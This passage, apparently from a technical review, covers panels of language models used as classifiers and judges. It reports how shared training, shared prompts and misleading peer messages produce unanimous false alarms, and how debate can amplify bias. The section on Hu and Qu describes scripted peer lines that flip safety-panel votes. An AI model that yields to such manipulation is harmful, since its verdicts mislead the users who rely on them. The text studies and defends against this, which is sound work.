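The pattern reverses when panels mix different models, clearly so in panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges in those panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The mixed judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the gain, although the persona experiments described earlier make the mix of models the likelier cause. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote among the mixed judges, which might have done as well as discussion.

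### Facts that members stop repeating

An argument can persuade members only while someone is still making it, and the facts behind it can drop out of the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of moral dilemmas and news stories among several members, gave each member a starting position and tracked which facts still appeared in anyone's statements. After three rounds, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the facts that mattered most to the question had disappeared, depending on the model, the topic and whose statements each member could read.

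Discussion itself caused much of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 dropped 67.8% of the important facts after three rounds of discussion, compared with 19.2% when its copies rewrote their statements without reading each other's. General statements survived better than specific details. This is a problem for a classification panel, because recognizing a false alarm often depends on a detail, such as whose diabetes the clinical note records.

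Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on moral cases selected because a single model had judged them correctly when given all the facts, and the panel got 19.2% of them wrong. Selecting the cases this way meant that the panel could not do better than the single model. Dividing up the facts and assigning positions may also have caused some of the errors before the discussion began.

Neither personas nor mixed models stopped panels from losing important facts. Members with a stubborn persona disagreed for longer but preserved hardly any more facts. Panels that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 still mentioned 59.8% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for panels of three GPT versions. A panel whose members all reread the full item in every round should lose fewer facts, since a detail that drops out of the discussion is still in the item. The risk is greater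 when each specialist has a different document, because the others can't look up a fact that its only reader stops mentioning.

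## What happens when the whole panel starts with the same bias?

In most of the discussions described so far, at least one member started with the right label. On some items nobody does, because all the members are biased in the same direction. If they are biased towards flagging, the panel raises a false alarm in the blind round and discussion usually leaves it in place, so the user sees a wrong verdict that several experts unanimously support.

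### Where a shared bias comes from

Members can pick up the same bias from their training, the instructions they all receive, or a message they all read before voting. The table applies each source of bias to the earlier clinical note example, in which the patient has symptoms of diabetes but no recorded diagnosis.

| Source of the bias | How all members could wrongly flag the note | Would different base models help? |
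|---|---|---|
| Common training | They have all learned to associate thirst and frequent urination with diabetes | Only if some models learned otherwise |
| Common prompt | The rule asks for notes "about diabetes" when the user wants recorded diagnoses | Hardly, since they all apply the same bad rule |
| Common message | A summary attached to the note calls the patient diabetic | Only if some models check the summary against the note |

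Common training is the hardest of these to observe. Overlapping training data could explain the similar errors that Kim and colleagues found across companies, but their study did not measure what caused the errors. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) compares versions of a model that learned to review conference papers from different amounts of AI-written reviews. With more AI-written reviews, the model's ratings clustered at 5 and 6. Among papers with an official rating of 3, the share that the model rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%, and the share it rated 3 fell from 36.0% to 21.8%. If several developers train on the same supply of AI-written text, their models could all become lenient in this way, although the experiment did not include a panel.

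A shared prompt can shift a whole panel's ratings in the same direction. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five models rated the same 120 papers under two prompts. With the standard prompt, all five models' average ratings were 0.4 to 2.9 points above the human reviewers' average. With a strict prompt, all five averages fell, three of them to below the human average. The average for the highest-rating model, from the Gemini 3.5 family, dropped by 1.3 points, but the model ranked the papers about as well as before (its rank correlation with the human ratings went from 0.45 to 0.46). A vote among the five would have produced higher or lower ratings depending on which prompt the user chose.

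Careful readers, whether people or language models, can make the same mistakes when they have all read the same message. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that two human reviewers who read the same AI assessment of a manuscript may make the same errors and overlook the same things. An editor may therefore learn more by giving the assessment to only one of them. In a panel of language models, the shared message could be a summary, an earlier model's label or the record of the discussion.

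Models don't share every bias to the same degree. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Recommending major revision or rejection for such an article is roughly a false alarm, though publication doesn't prove that an article is sound. One model did this for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. The four models together did it in 605 of 800 reviews, so the other two must each have done it for at least 85% of the articles. Three of the four were very harsh, and a majority vote would nearly always have overruled the lenient one. Their harshness didn't make the models reliable at finding real problems. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

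### Why discussion has little to work on

A panel without an agreement check also discusses unanimous false alarms, but its members only read several versions of the same mistake. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) calls this a shared misconception. Drawing on a 2024 analysis by Estornell and Liu, it attributes each member's answer partly to the member's own prior belief, which already favours the wrong answer, and partly to the influence of the other members' answers, which grows with the number who agree.

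The formula from the earlier theory section, in which members treat each other's arguments as independent evidence, shows how deliberation can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose a member has read the clinical note and gives the false rule, "symptoms are enough", a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Two colleagues then each offer an argument that is 1.5 times as likely under the false rule as under the true one. The odds rise to $1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \approx 3.4$, a probability of 77%. With four such colleagues it would be 88%, even though nobody has found anything new in the note. If the colleagues are copies of the same model, the member could have predicted their arguments and should barely have changed its estimate.

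A strong bias doesn't always produce unanimity. If each member has an independent 90% chance of wrongly flagging an item, a panel of three flags it unanimously 73% of the time, and a panel of nine 39% of the time. A larger panel is more likely to contain a dissenter, but that dissenter faces a larger majority. Thinking again doesn't help much when members misread the rule in the same way, as in the case of negative net correction described earlier. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, the rare reversals of a wrong consensus had the strongest association with the team's final accuracy.

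Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from the physics of magnets to explain how a slight bias can become a consensus. Let $m_t$ be the share of members who flag an item in round $t$ minus the share who don't. In a large group of identical members,

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right),$$

where $h$ is each member's own lean towards flagging, $J$ is how strongly colleagues' labels pull on it, and $T$ is the randomness of its answers. The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The lean combines a tendency towards the right answer with a bias from training, so on a negative item $h$ is positive when the bias outweighs the evidence.

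This example uses $J = 1$ and a small lean of $h = 0.1$. In the blind round, members can't see each other, so the term $J m_t$ is zero.

| Share of members who flag | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random answers ($T = 2$) | 52% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Less random answers ($T = 0.5$) | 60% | 77% | 93% | 98% |

The starting bias is the same in both rows. When $J/T$ is below 1, randomness keeps breaking up the agreement and the bias stays small. When it is above 1, agreement in one round produces more agreement in the next. The change is gradual in panels of three to ten members.

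Okawa found this pattern in two tasks. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano put together stock portfolios. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether a response from GPT-3.5 or one from GPT-4 was better. At a temperature of 0.1, the portfolio panel settled on American stocks and the judges on their own model's responses within one or two rounds, and both panels performed worse. At 0.8 or above, the initial bias spread much less. Mixing different members also weakened the effect. These models are old or small. Raising the temperature may also not be a good general remedy, since Borchers and colleagues found that it delayed agreement without making the labels more accurate.

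*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave every member the same biasing prompt. A judge chose between two responses and then debated a critic. The researchers ran each debate twice, once normally and once with a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the responses or adding a claim that most people prefer one of them, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. With R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B in both roles, swapping the order left 77.2% of verdicts unchanged before the debate and 69.6% after one round, and two more rounds made little difference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, the figure fell to 59.4%, but with Llama-3.3-70B it fell only to 75.4%.

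Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable even without bias and may explain part of the drop. Their other result is easier to interpret. When they added a member modified to remove its bias towards a particular position, the debates became less biased over successive rounds, so discussion did help once one member did not share the bias.

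Some evidence also suggests that discussion can weaken an error that most or all members start with. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave misleading information to one, two or three members of a three-member panel and compared debate with a vote among members who had received the same information. With one misinformed member, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ethics questions it was worse for all three models tested. With two or three, debate scored up to 0.24 higher than the vote for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. A likely explanation is that the false information conflicted with what the models had learned in training, so members could recover the right answer by arguing about it. Debate wouldn't correct a bias that comes from training in this way.

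### How one message defeats a vote

A plain vote has the same weakness if every member reads a misleading message first. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) measured how this affects false alarms. Six open models from five families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, labelled 200 items from each of six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. The items included requests to a chatbot, dialogues and descriptions of everyday actions.

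Each model labelled an item alone, then labelled it again after reading six lines attributed to other people. In one version, all six lines asserted the wrong label without giving a reason, for example "My current choice is A". In another, all six reviewers abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. All six models labelled the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after reading the six wrong lines.

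The table gives false-positive rates over all six datasets. The last column shows what the panel's rate would be if members had the same individual error rates but erred independently.

| What members saw | Average member | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

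When members judged alone, voting removed many false alarms, but far fewer than it would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two members' errors was 0.33, probably because some harmless items look suspicious to all the models.

The wrong message caused a different problem. The panel did exactly as badly as the formula for independent errors predicts, so the damage came from the message's effect on each member's own error rate. Most members ended up with error rates above one half, where voting makes errors worse. The match with the formula doesn't show that the members judged independently, because when a member flags almost everything, its errors hardly vary from item to item and so can show little correlation with other members' errors.

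Surprisingly, the average false-positive rate rose by 20 points even when the peers abstained, offering no label and no argument. In Hu and Qu's detailed counts for three of the datasets, OLMo-2-7B flagged all 1,800 items it read with abstaining peers, harmful and harmless alike, and gemma-2-9B flagged 1,776 (each item is counted up to three times because of repeated runs). Both models had effectively stopped classifying, possibly because they took being asked again as a sign that their first answer was wrong, as may also have happened in Shu's second look.

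Fewer than six wrong peers could change a model's answer. On two of the datasets, with the peers silent, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 44% of the harmless items it had first called safe. That rose to 78% when one peer called the item unsafe and 100% when three did. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer less readily, and its rate rose from 6% with none to 35% with three and 91% with six. Even among harmless items that a model had given the lowest possible harm score, 85.7% were relabeled unsafe.

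### A bias towards flagging

The same experiment shows why a panel's shared mistakes might mostly be false alarms. When the peers' message contradicted the label a model gave with silent peers, the model switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time if the peers called the item unsafe, but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time if they called it safe. The messages could be right or wrong, so the 16.8% figure includes cases where the peers were correctly disputing a false alarm.

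Wrong messages about harmful items did much less damage to the panel. The average member missed 22.1% of harmful items after peers had called them safe, up from 8.2% when peers were silent, but the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Most members resisted the message and usually outvoted those who did not.

However, the asymmetry is far from universal.

| Model | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
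|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| gemma-2-9B | 100% (24 cases) | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No cases | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed the peers in both directions, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B mostly ignored them. The last two models had already flagged nearly everything, so they account for almost half of the cases in which a model could have switched to "safe", and they never switched. Without them, the overall rates would be about 75% and 30%. That gap is still large, but it comes entirely from Mistral and Llama. A panel of other models could lack this bias or have the opposite one, like the models that defaulted to "no" on Bengali hate speech.

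The gap matters for a panel of simulated experts because the panel can clear a false alarm only if someone persuades the others not to flag. If the members respond to warnings and ignore reassurance, a medical records coder who correctly objects that the note contains no diagnosis will probably fail to persuade them, while a colleague who wrongly raises an alarm will succeed.

Several features of the experiment limit how far this applies. The peers were scripted text, and members never exchanged reasons and could not question anyone. All six peers were wrong by design, but in a real panel that would happen only on items that mislead everybody. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. In a smaller test on three datasets, each with at most 40 harmless items, Hu and Qu gave the same messages to four OpenAI models and counted how often the models switched from "safe"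 to "unsafe".

| Model | Switched to "unsafe", lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 100% on all three |
| gpt-4o-mini | 78% to 95% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 8% to 20% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 12% to 58% |

The newest of the four, gpt-5.4-mini, was more easily misled than gpt-4.1-mini on two of the three datasets, so a later release date doesn't guarantee resistance. Hu and Qu did not combine these models into panels, but the voting formula gives a rough idea of the result. If six members each switched 20% of the time, independently of each other, the panel would wrongly flag about 2% of the items. If each switched 58% of the time, it would wrongly flag about half. So the same panel design could be quite safe or nearly useless, depending on the models and the kind of item.

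### Shared blind spots without scripted peers

Language models also share blind spots when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this by having up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Reviewing a paper involves judgements similar to those in yes-or-no classification, such as whether the paper has a particular weakness and whether it should be accepted.

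The study followed the stages of a real conference. The models wrote independent reviews, read the authors' replies and discussed the paper with each other. A model acting as area chair, the person who weighs the reviews, then made the final decision. At each stage, Wei and colleagues compared the results with what human reviewers had written or decided about the same paper.

Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with each other. But when Wei and colleagues combined eight models, the panel scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people. Even the pooled reviews from all eight missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Voting cannot bring up a weakness that none of the models noticed, and discussion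 can do so only if it leads one of them to look at the paper differently.

In a study by Wei and colleagues, discussion apparently seldom corrected a bias that the whole panel shared. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study, the models' ratings moved closer together after the models read each other's reviews, but came no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

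The errors carried over into the final decisions. Newsroom America reports that when nine models acted as area chairs, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading the human ones. In one case, all nine voted to accept a paper that the conference had rejected, but most voted to reject it when given the human reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, since the conference had based its decision on them. But it shows that nine models can agree because of a flaw in what they all read.

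All of these results measure the models against human judgements, and human reviewers make mistakes too. In the main count of missed weaknesses, the models got no credit for a weakness that only they noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. So in some of the cases that Wei and colleagues count as shared error, the models may have been right and the people wrong.

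The two studies are compatible, because a single AI review can be excellent while seven more add little to it. If the models were mostly right when they disagreed with people, their agreement with each other would be a good sign. Testing this requires checking the disputed judgements against something other than reviewers' opinions, such as known errors. Hamroun's planted flaws provide such a test, and even the best of the four models missed about 40% of them.

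## What corrects the errors that discussion leaves in place?

After discussion, most of a panel's remaining errors are unanimous, so the final labels don't show which ones to doubt. Exclusion rules in prompts and instructions to voice dissent are meant to prevent such errors while members are still judging. Other remedies use what the panel has already produced. People can decide the disputed items, the system can abstain, a program can overturn the majority, or the designer can change how votes are combined into a label. Nearly all of these need some sign of doubt, such as a split blind vote or low stated confidence, so they are least effective against errors that every member makes confidently.

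### Sending disputed cases to people

The simplest remedy is to have a person decide every item on which the members disagreed in the blind round, before discussion removed most of the disagreement.

Disagreement points to difficult items. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where two models scored answers to riddles, human annotators disagreed more often on answers that divided the models. But the two models also shared about two thirds of their errors, and a reviewer who sees only disputed answers would miss those. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel judged whether programs were correct. It wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, compared with 7.5% when it was clear. It wrongly accepted 53.6% of faulty programs when the vote was close, and still accepted 39.1% when it was clear. Reviewing only the close votes would therefore catch many wrong rejections but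 leave a large share of the false positives in place.

In the main part of their tutoring study, He and colleagues used disputes to improve the labelling rules. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 utterances with an early version of the experts' codebook, the document that defines each label. The program measured disagreement on each utterance as

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n},$$

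where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. It is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if they choose six different labels. The program then picked 120 disputed utterances, and two experts labelled 60 each and explained their choices, without seeing what the models had chosen. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from these labels and explanations. To test each version of the codebook, the six models used it to label 4,032 other utterances, and the program combined their labels.

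| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by a model, with experts checking the edits | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions about the disputes | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and explanations | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Developed by the experts over six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

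The models could find the difficult cases but not resolve them, since rewriting the codebook without the experts did not help. Asking experts to approve the model's edits barely helped, so the experts had to make the judgements themselves.

A better rule applies to every item, including those on which all the models agree, while a person's decision on a disputed item corrects only that item. With revised rules, the F1 score rose most on the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement, from 0.295 to 0.568, but it also rose from 0.660 to 0.727 on the ten that had caused the least. Revising a rule is therefore one of the few remedies that could plausibly correct a misreading shared by all the models.

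The two experts had just spent six months on the task, and the test labels were their own decisions from that period. The experiment therefore shows that people who already know a task well can pass much of that knowledge to models in an afternoon, not that three hours of work can replace 300. It also covers only one project with 30 possible labels, and He and colleagues did not report false positives.

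Hiding the models' labels from the experts was probably important. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations and showed some of them a model's suggested tags. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The model appeared more accurate when the researchers judged it against these labels. A reviewer who sees a panel's unanimous verdict first may follow the majority, just as a panel member might.

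Human reviewers are scarce, and some panels disagree on most cases. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had them decide separately whether to remove 1,000 posts from a hate-speech collection. On 762 posts, fewer than four of the five agreed. To narrow these down, a program also measured how similar the copies' written reasons were.

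| Members' verdicts | Members' reasons | Posts | Average disagreement among human annotators (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts on which the members gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. The members seem to have noticed the same features of these posts but weighed them differently. Using this pattern to find the posts that most divided people gave an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a measure based on the votes alone. The advantage disappeared when all five members had the same instructions, so the role prompts were useful here for identifying decisions that depend on a moderator's priorities.

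Agreement for different reasons was also a better sign of an easy post than agreement for similar reasons, although the panel agreed for similar reasons on only 41 posts. However, Wawer and Chudziak predicted disagreement among people, not errors by the panel. If a post misled every member in the same way, the panel's responses would not reveal the error.

### Declining to decide

A system can also return no label when its evidence is weak. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off for this with a statistical guarantee. The model returns a set of plausible labels, and if the set contains more than one, the item goes to a person. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), but the numbers are invented.

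A panel of three judged nine clinical notes whose correct labels are known. Each member gave a probability for "flag" and for "no flag", and the program averaged the members' probabilities for each label. The averages for the correct label were 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Each note's score is 1 minus this average, so the scores run from 0.03 to 0.70, and a high score means the panel was badly wrong.

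The user now chooses an error allowance $\alpha$, say 10%. With $n$ notes, the cut-off is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest and rounding up. Here $n = 9$, so the position is $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ and the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.70. For a new note, the set includes every label with a score of at most 0.70, or equivalently a probability of at least 0.30.

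| New note | Votes to flag | Average probability of "flag" | Set of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 0.92 | Flag | The system flags it |
| B | 3 of 3 | 0.64 | Flag, no flag | A person decides |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0.52 | Flag, no flag | A person decides |

If the new note comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of being the highest. Otherwise it is no higher than 0.70, and the set contains the right label. The set therefore contains the right label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is called coverage, and it holds however poor the panel's probabilities are, although poor probabilities make the sets less useful.

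The method can catch a unanimous false alarm like note B, which all the members voted to flag without being very sure. If note A was flagged wrongly, the method will miss the error.

A system can have high coverage and still make many errors on the notes it decides alone. Suppose it handles 1,000 notes and 900 of its sets contain the right label. If 600 sets contain both labels, those can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the 400 notes that the system decided alone, and a quarter of those decisions are errors. The coverage guarantee is also an average over all notes, so if only 5% of notes are true cases, a system that never flags anything has 95% coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data.

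To limit false positives, it is better to set the cut-off for "no flag" using only negative items, a variant that Angelopoulos and Bates also cover. With an allowance of 10%, the system would then wrongly flag at most 10% of negative items on average without asking a person. Two other methods, *SCOPE* (2026) and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), limit the error rate among the verdicts the model gives, which is closer to what most users want. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also searches the web for evidence before abstaining.

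Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied conformal prediction to discussion among models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated ten-option exam questions over four rounds, including the blind round, and gave a probability for each option. On 586 of the 4,158 test questions, all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, and on 469 of those they had disagreed at the start.

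With an allowance of 5%, the method returned more than one option for 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%) and for about 1,100 of the 3,434 questions that the models unanimously got right. A person reviewing all of these answers would check more than three for each error found. The error rate among the remaining unanimous answers would be about 4.3%, compared with 14.6% among all unanimous answers.

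These averages hide large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers sent to a person | Unanimous right answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 158 of 162 | 330 of 344 |
| Engineering | 73 of 83 | 154 of 375 |
| Physics | 41 of 58 | 48 of 570 |
| Mathematics | 4 of 35 | 4 of 631 |

In law, the method sent nearly everything to a person. In mathematics, it let almost every unanimous error through, though it was working as designed. The 35 errors made up about 5% of the mathematics questions, which is the full error rate the method allows, so it could meet its target without catching them. A panel that is already right 95% of the time needs a smaller error allowance.

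Wang and colleagues also tried a plain rule that sends an item to a person whenever the top answer's average probability is below 95%. It caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and held back 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction is therefore hardly better at finding errors, but it adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist of options for the reviewer. The shortlist is useless for a yes-or-no label, since a list of two options includes every possible answer. The guarantee applies only to a round fixed in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option is left.

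### Overturning a majority

If a panel is still split after discussion, the minority may be right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models with different roles answer 1,754 questions and debate them for two rounds. The models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of these.

To find those cases, the researchers trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate. Most describe behaviour, such as whether the lone member kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often others endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight more by rating the arguments. For comparison, GPT-4o also read whole debates and decided directly whether to overturn the majority.

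| Who decides | Majorities overturned | Rightly | Wrongly | Share right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 48 | 39 | 9 | 81% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the debate | 164 | 70 | 94 | 43% | −1.4 points |
| Always the minority | 686 | 175 | 511 | 26% | −19.2 points |

GPT-4o was better than chance at spotting a right minority, but if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overturning majorities helps only when more than half of the reversals are right. This could also be a problem for panels in which a judge reads the discussion and decides alone. The classifier succeeded by rarely overturning the majority, and it recovered only 22% of the right minorities. Its behavioural features alone gave a gain of 1.25 points, so how members argued was more informative than GPT-4o's assessment of their arguments.

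The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He, Qiao and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each of the six question sets using the same predictions they scored. One of those sets had only 33 splits. A single cut-off for all six, also chosen afterwards, gave a gain of 1.1 points. The method needs labelled splits to learn from, and it can only help if splits remain after the discussion, which was rare in Shu's experiment. Even perfect reversals would have left 276 of the majority's 451 errors uncorrected.

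For a flagging task, the minimum success rate for corrections may have to be higher than one half. If a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, as in abstract screening, removing flags would do more harm than good even if 81% of the removals were correct.

### Choosing the decision rule

The rule for combining panel members' answers into a label can matter as much as the members themselves. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. On one collection of policies, the panel confirmed 32 contradictions by majority vote but only 12 when all three had to agree. That difference was larger than the sampling uncertainty.

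*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules for groups of three expert personas, all played by the same Llama 3 model. Under the four voting rules, the personas discussed the question and then voted. Under the three consensus rules, they refined a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. The table gives average scores for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. It omits one voting rule that usually ended without a decision because the personas approved every option.

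| Task | One model, step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exam | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder exam | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning questions. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule, because voting panels talked for 3.4 rounds on average and consensus panels for 1.4. The study also used models that are now old.

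The reading test comes closest to measuring false alarms, because some of its questions have no answer in the text and a model may give one anyway. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, especially when it had to be unanimous, but worse on questions that had an answer. A stricter rule for agreement therefore seems to act like a higher threshold for flagging, with fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

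In these panels, one member normally wrote the first answer and the others responded to it. On the multi-step questions, having every member draft its own answer first raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Letting members see only each other's previous solutions, with no other conversation, raised it by 7.4 points. Additional rounds before the vote lowered it slightly. All three results favour having members answer independently before a short discussion.

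When panel members share a known bias, the voting rule can compensate for it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on students' faulty programs. The models approved almost everything, and a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, the researchers needed human labels to find the best threshold, and more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still passed.

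If the user only wants to know how common something is, correcting the total is easier than correcting the labels. Jain and colleagues estimated each model's error rates from a small labelled set and adjusted for them, which cut the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. For a single model with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ that flags a share $P$ of items, the true share is

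$$\theta = \frac{P - f}{r - f}.$$

For the single pass in the earlier example, the formula gives $(0.27 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 0.10$, which is the true share.

No rule is best everywhere, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes choosing among rules with a small set of trusted labels before using the panel. On eight outside datasets, this method chose the plain majority every time, so a designer without labelled items should probably start with the plain majority.

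### A test for anyone building a panel

A test on labelled items can show whether a panel's discussion is worth having. Suppose a hospital wants to flag notes that record diabetes and has 200 labelled notes, 50 of which do. It should choose the prompts, cut-offs and decision rule using other notes first, so that the test on these 200 is fair.

The proposed panel has three different base models, a blind round and one discussion round. The discussion round takes about twice as much compute as the blind round because members read each other's reasons, so the whole panel uses about as much compute as nine separate answers. Every simpler arrangement gets the same amount of compute.

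| Arrangement, each at the cost of nine answers | False alarms (of 150) | Missed cases (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass with nine times the room to reason | 27 | 5 |
| Vote among nine answers from one model | 26 | 5 |
| Vote among nine answers, three from each model | 21 | 5 |
| Three models, each reconsidering twice alone, then a vote | 18 | 6 |
| Three models with discussion, then a vote | 15 | 9 |

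Discussion leaves the fewest false alarms and the most missed cases. To see how discussion produced this result, the hospital needs the blind labels, so the program must save them before the members see each other's answers.

| | Blind vote | Removed | Added | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 22 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Discussion produces seven fewer false alarms than the blind vote but misses four more true cases, so it is better only if a missed case is less than 1.75 times as harmful as a false alarm. Compared with three models reconsidering alone, it produces three fewer false alarms and misses three more true cases. If both methods cost the same to run, discussion is better only if a missed case is less harmful than a false alarm, which few hospitals would accept.

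Even the three false alarms may be due to chance. Suppose that among the 150 negative notes, discussion was right and reconsidering alone was wrong on seven, and the reverse was true on four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The hospital should count notes in this test, not individual members' votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence gave a significant difference in 79% of samples from one set of comparisons, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once.

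The blind labels also show how many errors human review could correct. Suppose the members split on 40 notes in the blind round, including 13 of the 22 false alarms and three of the five missed cases. If a clinician decided all 40 correctly, nine false alarms and two missed cases would remain, far fewer than after discussion. Those 11 errors are among the 160 notes on which the members agreed, about one in 15. To monitor such errors once the system is in use, the clinician should also check a random sample of unanimous notes without seeing the panel's label.

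Finally, the hospital should repeat the test with whatever else the members will read in practice. Hu and Qu recommend this because their panels failed when every member had read the same misleading message. They also advise reporting both the members' errors and the panel's. Each of the hospital's notes arrives with an automatic summary that sometimes wrongly labels a patient diabetic. The hospital attaches a summary with this mistake to all 150 negative notes and counts the false alarms again.

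| False alarms (of 150) | Note alone | Note with a wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 30 | 60 |
| Blind vote | 22 | 58 |
| After discussion | 15 | 63 |

With the wrong summary, voting hardly improves on the average member, and discussion adds false alarms instead of removing them. The hospital would gain more by withholding the summary from at least some members than by adding another round of discussion.
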